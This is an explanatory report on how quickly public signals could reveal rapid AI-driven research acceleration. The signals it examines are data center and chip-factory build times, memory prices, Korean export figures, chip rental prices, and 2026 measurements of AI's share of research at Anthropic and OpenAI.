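Lawmakers have set much shorter reporting deadlines for AI safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California's SB 53 gives them 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither deadline applies to spending, and a laboratory would not have to report an incident just because its AI systems suddenly doubled the pace of its research. California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are closer to what someone watching for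 a takeoff needs, but by default they are due only every three months.

The two laws also took far longer to make than their deadlines might suggest:

| Measure | Formal proposal | Adoption or signature | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC's half-yearly reports | January 1955 | June 1955 | 5 |
| SEC's quarterly Form 10-Q | September 1969 | October 1970 | 13 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 |
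| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 |
| SEC's Form 10-S | May 2026 | None by December 5, 2026 | 7 so far |

A law can take months to come into force after it is adopted. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, about 22 months after lawmakers introduced it. California had a head start because its legislature had debated and passed a broader AI safety bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed.

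The same approach could work for spending. If companies had to report very large orders for computing power within four business days of signing, outsiders would learn of them without waiting for the payment, the end of the quarter or the accounts. Companies could use Form 8-K, which already exists for such reports. A government would need to introduce the requirement well before a takeoff, because only one of the five measures in the table, the one from 1955, went from proposal to adoption within six months, and the invented example allows six months for the entire response.

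## How long Colossus, Abilene, Hyperion and a TSMC factory take to build

If companies had to report large orders within days, outsiders would know that new computing power was coming but not when it would start to work, because lead times vary widely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 chips running in Memphis about four months after work began on the site. Meta began clearing land in Louisiana in December 2024 and may not run any AI chips there until the end of 2028.

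The table compares four data center sites. The dates, many of them estimates, come from Epoch AI's pages *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Hyperion*. Capacity is in megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment itself. Months count from the start of site work.

| Site | Site work begins | First computing | Months | Larger capacity | Months |
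|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 2024 | Aug 2024 (35 MW) | 4 | 340 MW, Jul 2025 | 15 |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 (239 MW) | 8 | 946 MW, Jun 2026 | 16 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | Sep 2025 (103 MW) | 16 | 824 MW, Nov 2026 | 29 |
| Hyperion | Dec 2024 | End of 2028 (1,117 MW, expected) | 48 | 2,064 MW, end of 2029 (expected) | 60 |

### Colossus and the 122 days

On September 2, 2024, Musk announced that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips had come online after 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it had been told to expect the build to take 24 months.

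xAI saved time by moving into a former Electrolux factory. The 122 days also cover only work on the site, not the search for it. Epoch AI puts the usual wait for a large chip order at about half a year, so xAI had probably secured many of its chips before the count began. The last stage was very quick: Jon Peddie Research gives 19 days from the arrival of the first rack of servers to the start of training.

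SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, claims even shorter times for Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a document it filed to sell shares to the public, the first cluster of about 110,000 newer Nvidia chips took 91 days and the second took 64. By Epoch AI's dates, 233 days passed between the first land clearing and the first cluster, and another 169 before the second. Both companies' figures can be right if SpaceX started counting once the building was ready for equipment. Epoch AI thinks the first cluster was running on October 19, 2025, and 91 days before that was July 20, almost five months after the land clearing.

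xAI's claim that it doubled Colossus 1 in 92 days has the same problem, since the company's own timeline puts 154 days between the first 100,000 chips and the full 200,000. The shortest times that companies advertise are closer to installation times than to lead times.

Electricity limited how fast both Colossus sites could grow. SpaceX says it built quickly partly because it has its own generators and batteries, which reduce the wait for grid power. It put gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have done so to get approval faster. Grid equipment took longer. At Colossus 1, a third substation looked finished in September 2025, but Epoch AI did not see it connected to the building until February 2026.

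Colossus 2 is still growing. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, two years after the land clearing.

### Abilene, one building at a time

The campus in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program led by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the chips for OpenAI. According to Baxtel, a data center directory, land clearing began in May 2024, almost eight months before OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025.

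The site already had a 200 MW substation, enough for the first two buildings. According to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, Crusoe ordered its first gas turbines in December 2024 and applied for an air permit a month later. It finished 360 MW of on-site generation in January 2026, 13 months after the first order.

Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by late September. Epoch AI estimates that a building there takes about 16 months from land clearing to operation. That is faster than the two years SpaceX cites as the industry benchmark for a 100 MW data center on empty land. The whole campus has taken longer because Crusoe built it in phases. On September 10, 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI extrapolated its November date for the last two from the pace of an earlier building.

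### Hyperion's wait for electricity

Meta approached the utility Entergy Louisiana in January 2024 to find a site with enough power, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta Hyperion AI Data Center*. The company announced the project that December, then a $10 billion data center (Fortune, 2026). Meta has since committed more than $50 billion and raised the planned capacity to 5,000 MW, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

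Construction at Hyperion has gone quickly. In September 2026 three buildings were complete and their cooling was nearly finished. But Entergy doesn't expect the two gas plants beside the campus to run until the end of 2028, and a third plant nearby will follow in 2029. Epoch AI bases its dates for Hyperion on those plants, so it estimates that finished buildings will stand without power for more than two years. Meta could start sooner if it found temporary power, as xAI did. Otherwise the first phase will take almost five years from when Meta first approached the utility. The larger campus depends on seven new gas plants.

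### TSMC's factories in Arizona

A company that wants far more chips than the world produces has to wait for new chip factories (fabs). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Its first Arizona fab reached volume production in late 2024 (City of Phoenix, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*). Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC had struggled to find enough skilled workers to install the equipment.

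At the second fab, most of the wait comes after construction. TSMC finished the building in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council, but Chen reported that equipment would not move in until the last quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the target for volume production as the second half of 2027, 27 to 32 months after the building was finished. TSMC originally aimed for 2026 but delayed the start to 2027 or 2028, according to Fortune. In January 2026 it moved the start up from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

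In between, according to Tom's Hardware, workers first finish the mechanical and electrical systems, then the internal infrastructure, including air conditioning. They check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable before bringing in the production tools. TSMC must also transfer a manufacturing process with thousands of steps to the new plant and verify that it works there.

According to SemiWiki, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and then another one to two years after that. The third Arizona fab fits that pattern, since TSMC broke ground in 2025 and plans to move in equipment in September 2027. TSMC is preparing the site for a fourth fab. It broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, without giving a production date.

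TSMC can build faster in Taiwan. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reported in October 2026 that a new fab there would start production in the first half of 2028, only 14 to 20 months later. TSMC may have begun preparing well before the report, so the full lead time is probably longer. TSMC is also converting some older production lines to the more advanced process, which adds advanced chips without a new factory.

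### Epoch AI's lead times and the trillion-dollar cluster

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long each kind of expansion takes:

| Main constraint | Investment in computing power | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
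| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The two years for upgrading a fab include a wait of 12 to 18 months for machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, plus time to install them and reach a good yield of working chips. The figure for a new fab includes permits and other preparation as well as construction.

Actual build times fall on both sides of these estimates. Abilene, which Epoch AI values at $31 billion, took 29 months, close to the table's estimate. Colossus 2 reached a value of $36 billion in under 16 months, while Hyperion's first phase, at $42 billion, is on course to take four years.

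Lead times, which economists call "time to build", are long in the ordinary industries that AI depends on. Epoch AI cites construction times of about 2.5 years for US fabs between 2010 and 2020, and two to six years for the largest US power plants. Federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, though not every project needs one. By those standards, Colossus and Abilene started computing quickly. Hyperion is slow because it has to wait for power plants, and its schedule looks much like a power plant's.

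Epoch AI uses its estimates to argue that growth in computing power will slow. OpenAI had about $15 billion of computing power in 2025, and its stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. Reaching $1 trillion requires about 67-fold growth, which would take 5.3 years at that rate, until around 2030. But Epoch AI adds about a year of lead time for each tenfold increase, and 67-fold growth is 1.8 such increases. A single delay of that length would push the date back roughly two years. Epoch AI lets the delays accumulate, because investors wait to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and arrives at about 2035, which implies average growth closer to 1.5-fold a year.

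The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI usually says each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, but in one place it says eight months, and it accepts that four months is plausible.

So far the slowdown hasn't appeared. *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's summary of its research, reports that the record for power capacity at one site doubles every ten months, which means it grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. Epoch AI's model assumes a constant cost per watt, so in the model the value of the largest site has grown at about the same rate. The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, but part of that growth comes from better chips. Spending has kept pace too. Meta's capex forecast for 2026 is about twice what it spent in 2025, and capex in SpaceX's AI business was $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate 2.4 times its total for 2025.

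This is a weak test because many of the sites now running were under construction before Epoch AI made its forecast, and the predicted delays are largest at scales that nobody has reached. Record sites are also an imperfect stand-in for one company's total computing power.

A more basic objection is that companies can build several sites at once. By April 2026 all seven US Stargate sites showed active development, with more than 9,000 MW of total facility power planned, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Most of the newer sites began between mid-2025 and early 2026 and should finish in late 2028. A company with enough money, chips and generators can therefore grow tenfold without waiting longer for any single site. Epoch AI's delays accumulate because managers wait for the returns from each step, which they don't do when they build in parallel.

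Build times may even be getting shorter. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) tracks 138 projects by satellite and finds that build times have fallen by five months. SynMax sells such data, and its finding covers only projects that break ground, so it leaves out any still waiting for permits or power.

### Dating a site from satellite images

Epoch AI dates three milestones for each site. It counts construction as started when images or local permits show land clearing or building work, and the site as operational when documents or images indicate that it is drawing power for its equipment. The third milestone is when total facility power, including cooling and other overheads, reaches 1,000 MW.

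The date a building starts operating is the hardest to see from above because the final work happens indoors. By default, Epoch AI assumes operation starts 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time to install racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence of both.

Hyperion shows why that exception matters. An image from April 19, 2026 showed finished roofs on the first two buildings, and 150 days later was September 16. An image from September 19 showed the buildings' cooling nearly complete, but the gas plants were still more than two years away.

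To estimate capacity, Epoch AI counts the cooling units outside a building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Where it could compare its estimates of IT power with other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Analysts make larger errors when they mistake one type of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an unrealistic estimate of 1,500 MW for a single building.

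Images can still help check companies' claims. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1,000 MW, Epoch AI's images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Epoch AI's timing has tended to be too optimistic. On April 17, 2026, it estimated that four buildings at Abilene were operating. Five days later, Oracle reported 200 MW in operation, which meant that only two were. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1,000 MW of facility power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Its later estimates put the dates between April and June for Colossus 2 and around November for Abilene. The forecast for Hyperion's first phase has moved from January 2028 to the end of that year.

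Epoch AI's database is also missing many sites. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Standard Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and some local governments don't put permits online. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so its work is harder for others to repeat.

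### Visible sites and invisible costs

The next table compares the dates of the first visible site work and the first published accounts that could include some of the cost. For Abilene, it counts only Oracle's spending on chips, because Crusoe and OpenAI do not publish quarterly accounts.

| Site | First visible work | First accounts that could include costs | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 24, 2024 | SpaceX's share filing, May 20, 2026 | 25 |
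| Colossus 2 | Feb 28, 2025 | SpaceX's share filing, May 20, 2026 | 15 |
| Abilene | May 31, 2024 | Oracle's quarterly results, Sep 2025 | 15 |
| Hyperion | Dec 20, 2024 | Meta's quarterly results, Jan 29, 2025 | 1 |

The long gaps for Colossus arose because xAI was a private company. Willison (2026) quoted the SpaceX filing on May 20, 2026, more than 20 months after the first 100,000 chips came online. The filing gives capex for the whole AI business, $12.7 billion in 2025, a total that doesn't show how much went to each site. Now that SpaceX has filed to sell shares, the costs of later sites should become public sooner.

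Spending on Hyperion could appear in Meta's accounts within weeks, but the first payments for land clearing would have been too small to notice in the $14.8 billion of capex that Meta reported for that quarter. Meta also sold a majority stake in the site to the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and became a tenant, according to gentic.news' *Hyperion*, so some of the construction cost may reach Meta's accounts later, as lease payments.

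Images therefore have an advantage even when accounts are published quickly, because they show which site is growing, but only if someone is looking at them. Epoch AI launched its public database in November 2025 and reconstructed the start date for Colossus 1 after the fact. In April 2024 the visible change was a new road beside an old factory, which few people would have recognized as the start of the world's largest AI cluster.

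Epoch AI's cost figures can't replace company accounts either, because Epoch assumes $38 billion for every 1,000 MW of IT power and counts the cost only when a site starts operating. Its current figure for Hyperion is therefore zero, although Meta has already signed contracts worth more than $1.6 billion with Louisiana companies alone.

Satellite images also can't show what the chips are doing. In May 2026 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips. Epoch AI's next image, from June 15, showed no major changes. A laboratory could take over an entire site during a takeoff without changing how the buildings look.

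### What a company could add in 4, 12 and 36 months

In the first four months after deciding to add computing power, a company could mostly use only capacity that already exists. Renting is the fastest way to get it, and is now possible at far larger scales than the $30 million in Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by June 1, less than a month after announcing the deal, and Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the two Colossus sites. Such a deal gives one laboratory more computing power without adding to the world's total, and it need not raise anyone's capex.

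A company can add new hardware within four months only if it has already lined up a building, power and chips. It could then add a few hundred megawatts, as SpaceX's 220 MW cluster, built in 64 days, suggests. If it has not already ordered the chips, the usual half-year wait for them would be longer than the four months available.

Twelve months would be enough for a large chip order and, for a very fast builder, the first phase of a new site. Colossus 2 had 239 MW after eight months and 490 MW after 13. Abilene had nothing running after a year. Additional chip-making machines would take at least a year to arrive, so the company could get more chips mainly by outbidding other customers or persuading TSMC to convert production lines.

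In 36 months a company could finish one or more campuses the size of Abilene if it could get the power. Musk has set a more ambitious goal for SpaceX of about 15,000 MW of power plant capacity by the end of 2027, which already allows for some projects running late, according to Bavto (2026). A company that followed Hyperion's schedule would have no computing power from the site after 36 months. In the same time TSMC could upgrade existing fabs and perhaps open one in Taiwan, but a new fab in a new location would probably not yet be in full production.

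## The memory-chip shortage of 2025 and 2026 in prices and monthly data

When buyers want more chips than existing factories can make, they have to outbid each other, so prices usually rise before the extra spending appears in company accounts. The memory shortage that began in 2025 is a recent example, and market researchers recorded much of it week by week.

The shortage affects two main kinds of chip: DRAM, the working memory of phones, PCs and servers, and NAND flash, which stores files. Large customers negotiate contract prices with the makers, often for a quarter at a time. Spot prices are for immediate delivery.

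### From glut to shortage

In early 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Inventory returned to normal by 2024, but prices were still weak a year later. The market research firm TrendForce forecast in *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* that contract prices for conventional DRAM would fall 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025.

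According to TechInsights, spot prices began to rise sharply in May 2025. TrendForce's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* forecast that prices for consumer DDR4, an older type of DRAM, would rise by more than 40% in the third quarter as the industry moved to a newer generation. It forecast a rise of only 3–8% for server DRAM, the kind data centers buy, so AI was not the obvious cause.

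Demand from data centers became clearer in September. On September 10, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that server contract prices for the fourth quarter were rising, while spot trading in the newer DDR5 was still quiet. Two weeks later, TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise more than 10% and said strong demand from US cloud companies was shrinking chipmakers' inventories. By October 15, according to TrendForce, sellers were holding back inventory and some suppliers had stopped quoting prices.

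The forecasts then rose quickly. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025) put the fourth-quarter rise for PC memory at 25–30%. A later TrendForce report, listed by the reseller GII Research, put the rise for server memory at 43–48%. For the first quarter of 2026, TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* forecast another 55–60% for conventional DRAM and more than 60% for server DRAM. Together, the two server forecasts imply that server memory prices more than doubled in six months.

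Adding supply takes much longer. The report listed by GII Research forecast that makers would speed up process upgrades and bring forward some cleanroom construction, but only slightly. In January 2026 TrendForce reported that the US memory maker Micron would buy an existing factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, which would add to DRAM supply in 2027.

| Event | Date | Months after spot prices began to rise |
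|---|---|---|
| Spot prices begin to soar | May 2025 | 0 |
| Server contract prices for the fourth quarter rising | September 2025 | 4 |
| TrendForce reports Micron's factory purchase | January 2026 | 8 |
| Micron's factory adds supply | 2027 | 20–31 |
| Market research firm IDC expects relief | Second half of 2028 | 38–43 |

IDC's December 2026 forecast shows how the shortage was hurting the phone and PC markets. AI orders and supply agreements had taken about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. IDC expected the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and by another 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expected phone shipments to fall by 14% and then 12.6%, and PC shipments by about as much. It also expected makers to sell around 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, a third of the 533 million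 sold in 2025.

*Chip inflation drives phone prices higher, clouds 2027 demand* (Liu, 2026) reports that phone makers had already raised prices in early 2026, which hurt sales. Someone who waited for phone prices to rise would therefore have noticed the shortage at least seven months after spot prices began to rise sharply.

### Why prices move before quantities

If data centers suddenly want more memory when factories are already running at full capacity, memory makers can add only a little output for a year or more, by upgrading production lines or switching them from one product to another. Most of the extra memory for data centers has to be memory that other customers would otherwise have bought, so the price rises until enough of those customers buy less.

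Two elasticities determine how far the price has to rise. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which makers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If demand would grow by *s* percent at the old price, and the price rises by *p* percent, then buyers want *s* − (demand elasticity × *p*) percent more memory than before. Makers supply (supply elasticity × *p*) percent more. Setting the two equal gives

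price change ≈ demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If demand rises by 20%, with a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, the price rises by 20 ÷ 0.6, or about 33%, while output rises by only 3.3%. The demand shift is therefore easier to see in prices, where the change is ten times as large as in the number of chips produced. Supply becomes more elastic once new factories open. At a supply elasticity of 1, the same demand shift raises both price and output by about 13%, so the price falls from its peak as output catches up.

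The price can also change before the accounts do, because sellers raise it when orders exceed what they can deliver, and buyers may not pay until months later. In the invented example with a 10.5-month detection delay, a price signal would avoid the three-month booking delay and the 2.5-month reporting lag, cutting the detection delay to five months. A government that needed six months to respond would then finish after 11 months, just within a one-year takeoff.

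Estimating the size of the shock from the price is much less reliable. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put some DRAM contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 at about five times their level a year earlier. For changes that large, the approximation has to use logarithms. With the elasticities above, a fivefold price implies that demand at the old price grew 2.6-fold, which is hard to believe for all memory buyers together. If the elasticities add up to 0.2 instead of 0.6, demand growth of 38% is enough to explain the same price. Nobody knows the short-run elasticities precisely, so the price is better evidence that demand has outgrown supply than of how much demand has grown.

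### Exports and revenue, every ten days or every month

Samsung and SK hynix, two of the largest memory makers, are based in South Korea, which publishes some of the world's fastest trade data. Its customs service reports exports for the first 10 and the first 20 days of each month, and the trade ministry reports the full month. The Korea Herald's *Exports more than double in 1st 10 days of Nov* (2026) reported the 10-day figures on November 11, one day after the period ended. The 20-day figures came out on Monday, November 23, and the full month's on December 1.

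By the formula used earlier for company reports, the average shipment is six days old when it appears in ten-day figures published the day after the period ends, and 16 days old when it appears in the monthly figures. The average payment in the results Meta published in October 2026 was 67 days old.

South Korea's chip exports reached $38.5 billion in the first 20 days of November 2026, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026). For the full month they were $62.98 billion, up 259%, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

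Calendar differences distort growth figures more over short periods. Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports double in 20 days of October on semiconductor boom* (2026) reported that total exports rose 105.4% from a year earlier, but only 65.9% per working day, because the Chuseok holiday fell in October in 2025 and in September in 2026. Chip exports for the first 20 days of the month grew 40% from October to November, but only about 14% per working day. The October period had 13 working days and the November period had 16, judging by the daily averages in that report and in Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports more than double in 1st 20 days of November* (2026).

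Export figures also combine price and volume. EconoTimes' *South Korea’s Exports Cross $1 Trillion as Chip Shipments Surge* (2026) noted that higher memory prices raised the value of South Korea's exports. If the average price rises to 3.6 times its earlier level, export value can rise 259% with no increase in the number of chips shipped. During this shortage, the trade data partly reflected the price increase, but later than price data did. They are more useful alongside prices, since a rise in exports while prices stay flat would suggest that more chips were shipped.

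TSMC, like other companies listed in Taiwan, must publish each month's revenue by about the 10th of the following month, so a sale is about 25 days old on average when it is reported. The figure covers processors and not memory. SemiAnalysis described TSMC's capacity for one of its most advanced processes as tight in early 2026, so monthly revenue, like Nvidia's 2023 forecast, probably reflected supply more than demand.

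### What it costs to rent an AI chip

Rental prices come closest to measuring demand for AI computing itself. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the price of renting an Nvidia H100 chip for a year. The price rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then some providers had no chips left to rent, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps AI laboratories find chips, so it has a financial interest in the market, but it checks the survey against actual transactions.

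SemiAnalysis also calculates an index every hour, mainly from prices it collects online, but even hourly updates did not reveal the shortage. According to the history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the H100 index was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Providers of on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long contract, tend to keep a fixed price and change it only occasionally. In February 2026 they sold out instead of raising prices. SemiAnalysis concludes that the share of chips in use is a better fast indicator of on-demand rentals than the price.

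| Data | Frequency | Publication delay | Behavior in this episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory prices | Weekly and monthly reports | Days at most | Spot prices up from May 2025, server contracts up sharply from the fourth quarter |
| South Korean exports | Three times a month | 1–3 days | Chip exports up 259% in November 2026, partly because of prices |
| TSMC revenue | Monthly | About 10 days | Limited by tight factory capacity |
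| H100 rental, one-year contract | Monthly survey | Same month | Up 38% from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| H100 rental, composite index | Hourly | Within the hour | Almost flat over the same months |

Memory prices rose before chip rental prices and partly caused their rise. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers responded to expensive memory in January 2026 by raising their prices more than their costs had risen. Some cloud operators then delayed or canceled new installations, which left fewer chips to rent. Demand was also growing strongly, so the 38% rise in rental prices reflects both limited supply and higher demand.

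Rental prices had fallen for most of the AI boom. In the first half of 2023, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour. At its low in October 2025, the price was about 44% below the middle of that range, even though the hyperscalers had more than doubled their spending in between. Supply had grown, and newer chips did the same work more cheaply. Rental prices can therefore fall while demand grows rapidly.

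By late November 2026, reports disagreed even on whether chip rental prices were rising or falling. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported rising rental prices, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The two reports may have covered different chips or contract lengths.

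### Falling prices as a sign that AI is spreading

Economists who study how AI spreads through the economy look for price declines. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) treats AI as a form of capital made up of software, data and computing power. It argues that the quality-adjusted rental price of this capital is a leading indicator of how widely other businesses will use it.

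Their argument starts from what an owner must charge to rent out equipment:

rental price = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected rate of price decline)

The last term covers the owner's loss as newer equipment gets cheaper relative to other goods. (The draft's main equation subtracts this term, but the derivation in its footnote implies adding it.) If the terms in brackets stay constant, the rental and purchase prices fall at the same rate. A steady fall then means that productivity is growing faster among AI producers than in the rest of the economy. Cheaper AI gives other companies a reason to use more of it in place of labor, but adoption comes later because they first have to reorganize their work.

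Most businesses rent AI by paying for tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads or writes, so Bontadini and colleagues estimate the trend from the token prices of leading models released between March 2023 and March 2026. The price fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after adjusting for the models' capabilities. The regression includes only 19 releases, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted annual fall runs from 14% to 56%. The adjustment is also questionable because it divides each price by the model's score on Epoch AI's capability index, and a score of 150 on that index doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

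The price of AI services can fall while the hardware that produces them gets more expensive. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) found that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions in 2026. EconoTimes reported that paid token use rose 79% between October and November while the average price fell 39%, so spending grew only 8%.

A takeoff driven by better software could produce the same pattern, since each chip would do more valuable work and each task would cost less. But Phillips attributes the cheaper tokens to open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which requires a takeoff. Token prices may also fall only late in a takeoff, because a laboratory could automate its research and keep the resulting models to itself, in which case customers would see no change in price.

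### Supply cuts, stockpiles, tariffs and unknown users

AI demand only partly explains the first jump in memory prices in 2025. Since April, Korean and US makers had been announcing plans to reduce or stop supplies of an older type of memory used in phones and laptops, and buyers rushed to secure what was left. TrendForce expected that memory's contract price to rise by 23–28% in the third quarter. The much smaller rise in server memory prices was a better indicator of AI demand.

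Stockpiling made the later increase larger. In October 2025, PC makers bought early because they expected prices to rise again, and TrendForce reported that sellers were holding back stock for the same reason. Some of the chips PC makers bought went into storage. When buyers stop adding to their stocks, prices can fall even if memory use keeps growing.

Tariffs can also change when companies buy. TrendForce's *Downstream Inventory Reduction Eases DRAM Price Decline in 2Q25* (2025) found that companies had moved shipments into the first quarter to get ahead of US tariff increases. These early shipments, which were unrelated to AI, used up stocks and slowed the fall in prices.

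Following the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory most closely tied to AI because it sits next to the processor in AI chips, would not have solved the problem. AI demand raised the price of the memory that AI companies had not already secured. In late 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* forecast that HBM contract prices would fall below the previous year's, because three makers were competing for orders and buyers had healthy stocks. It forecast that ordinary DDR5 would become more expensive throughout 2026.

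Even when AI demand is the cause, prices don't show which buyers are responsible. The largest AI labs rent most of their chips on four- or five-year contracts, while the one-year market that SemiAnalysis follows mainly serves smaller customers and the labs' overflow. Suppose one lab buys 5% of all memory and doubles its orders because its AI systems have started to speed up research. With the elasticities used above, the price would rise by about 8%. Server memory prices were expected to rise by up to that much in the third quarter of 2025, before anyone spoke of a severe shortage.

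A rented chip may not be in use. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). A laboratory in the early months of a takeoff could also move chips it already rents from serving customers to research. This would require no new order, so it would not directly affect the rental price of chips or the price of memory.

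## What spending reports showed in 2026 while AI took over more AI research

A laboratory can speed up its research without ordering more chips by moving some of those it has from serving customers to research. The year 2026 is a partial test of how much outsiders could have learned from spending data in such a case. AI took over a growing share of the research at two leading laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, while the hyperscalers published capex and guidance on their usual schedule. Nobody has established that a takeoff began that year, but the change inside the laboratories was large enough that a useful warning signal should have shown it.

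### How Anthropic, OpenAI and METR measured the change

In September, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Chan and colleagues, whose paper came out on September 28, describe the increase as a rise from 1% in five months.

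IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic measured AI's contribution to its research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task. A separate Claude model graded the results on Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). No work reached AL5, but more than 90% reached at least the level at which AI collaborates with a person.

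An AI grader may be too generous to AI, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. But the same bias would presumably have affected the February figure, so the rise is harder to dismiss than the level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as one of three that would help the public follow the laboratories' work, along with measurements of how AI agents are overseen and how computing power is divided between uses.

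AI use looks more impressive when measured by hours worked. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. But people struggled to keep up. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced.

OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company based the announcement on its own measurements, including how much its researchers used coding agents, how much code they contributed and how many experiments they ran. It warned that overall progress would probably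 not keep pace with those numbers, because research has many other bottlenecks. Two days later, Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents did three days of work for every day a human researcher worked.

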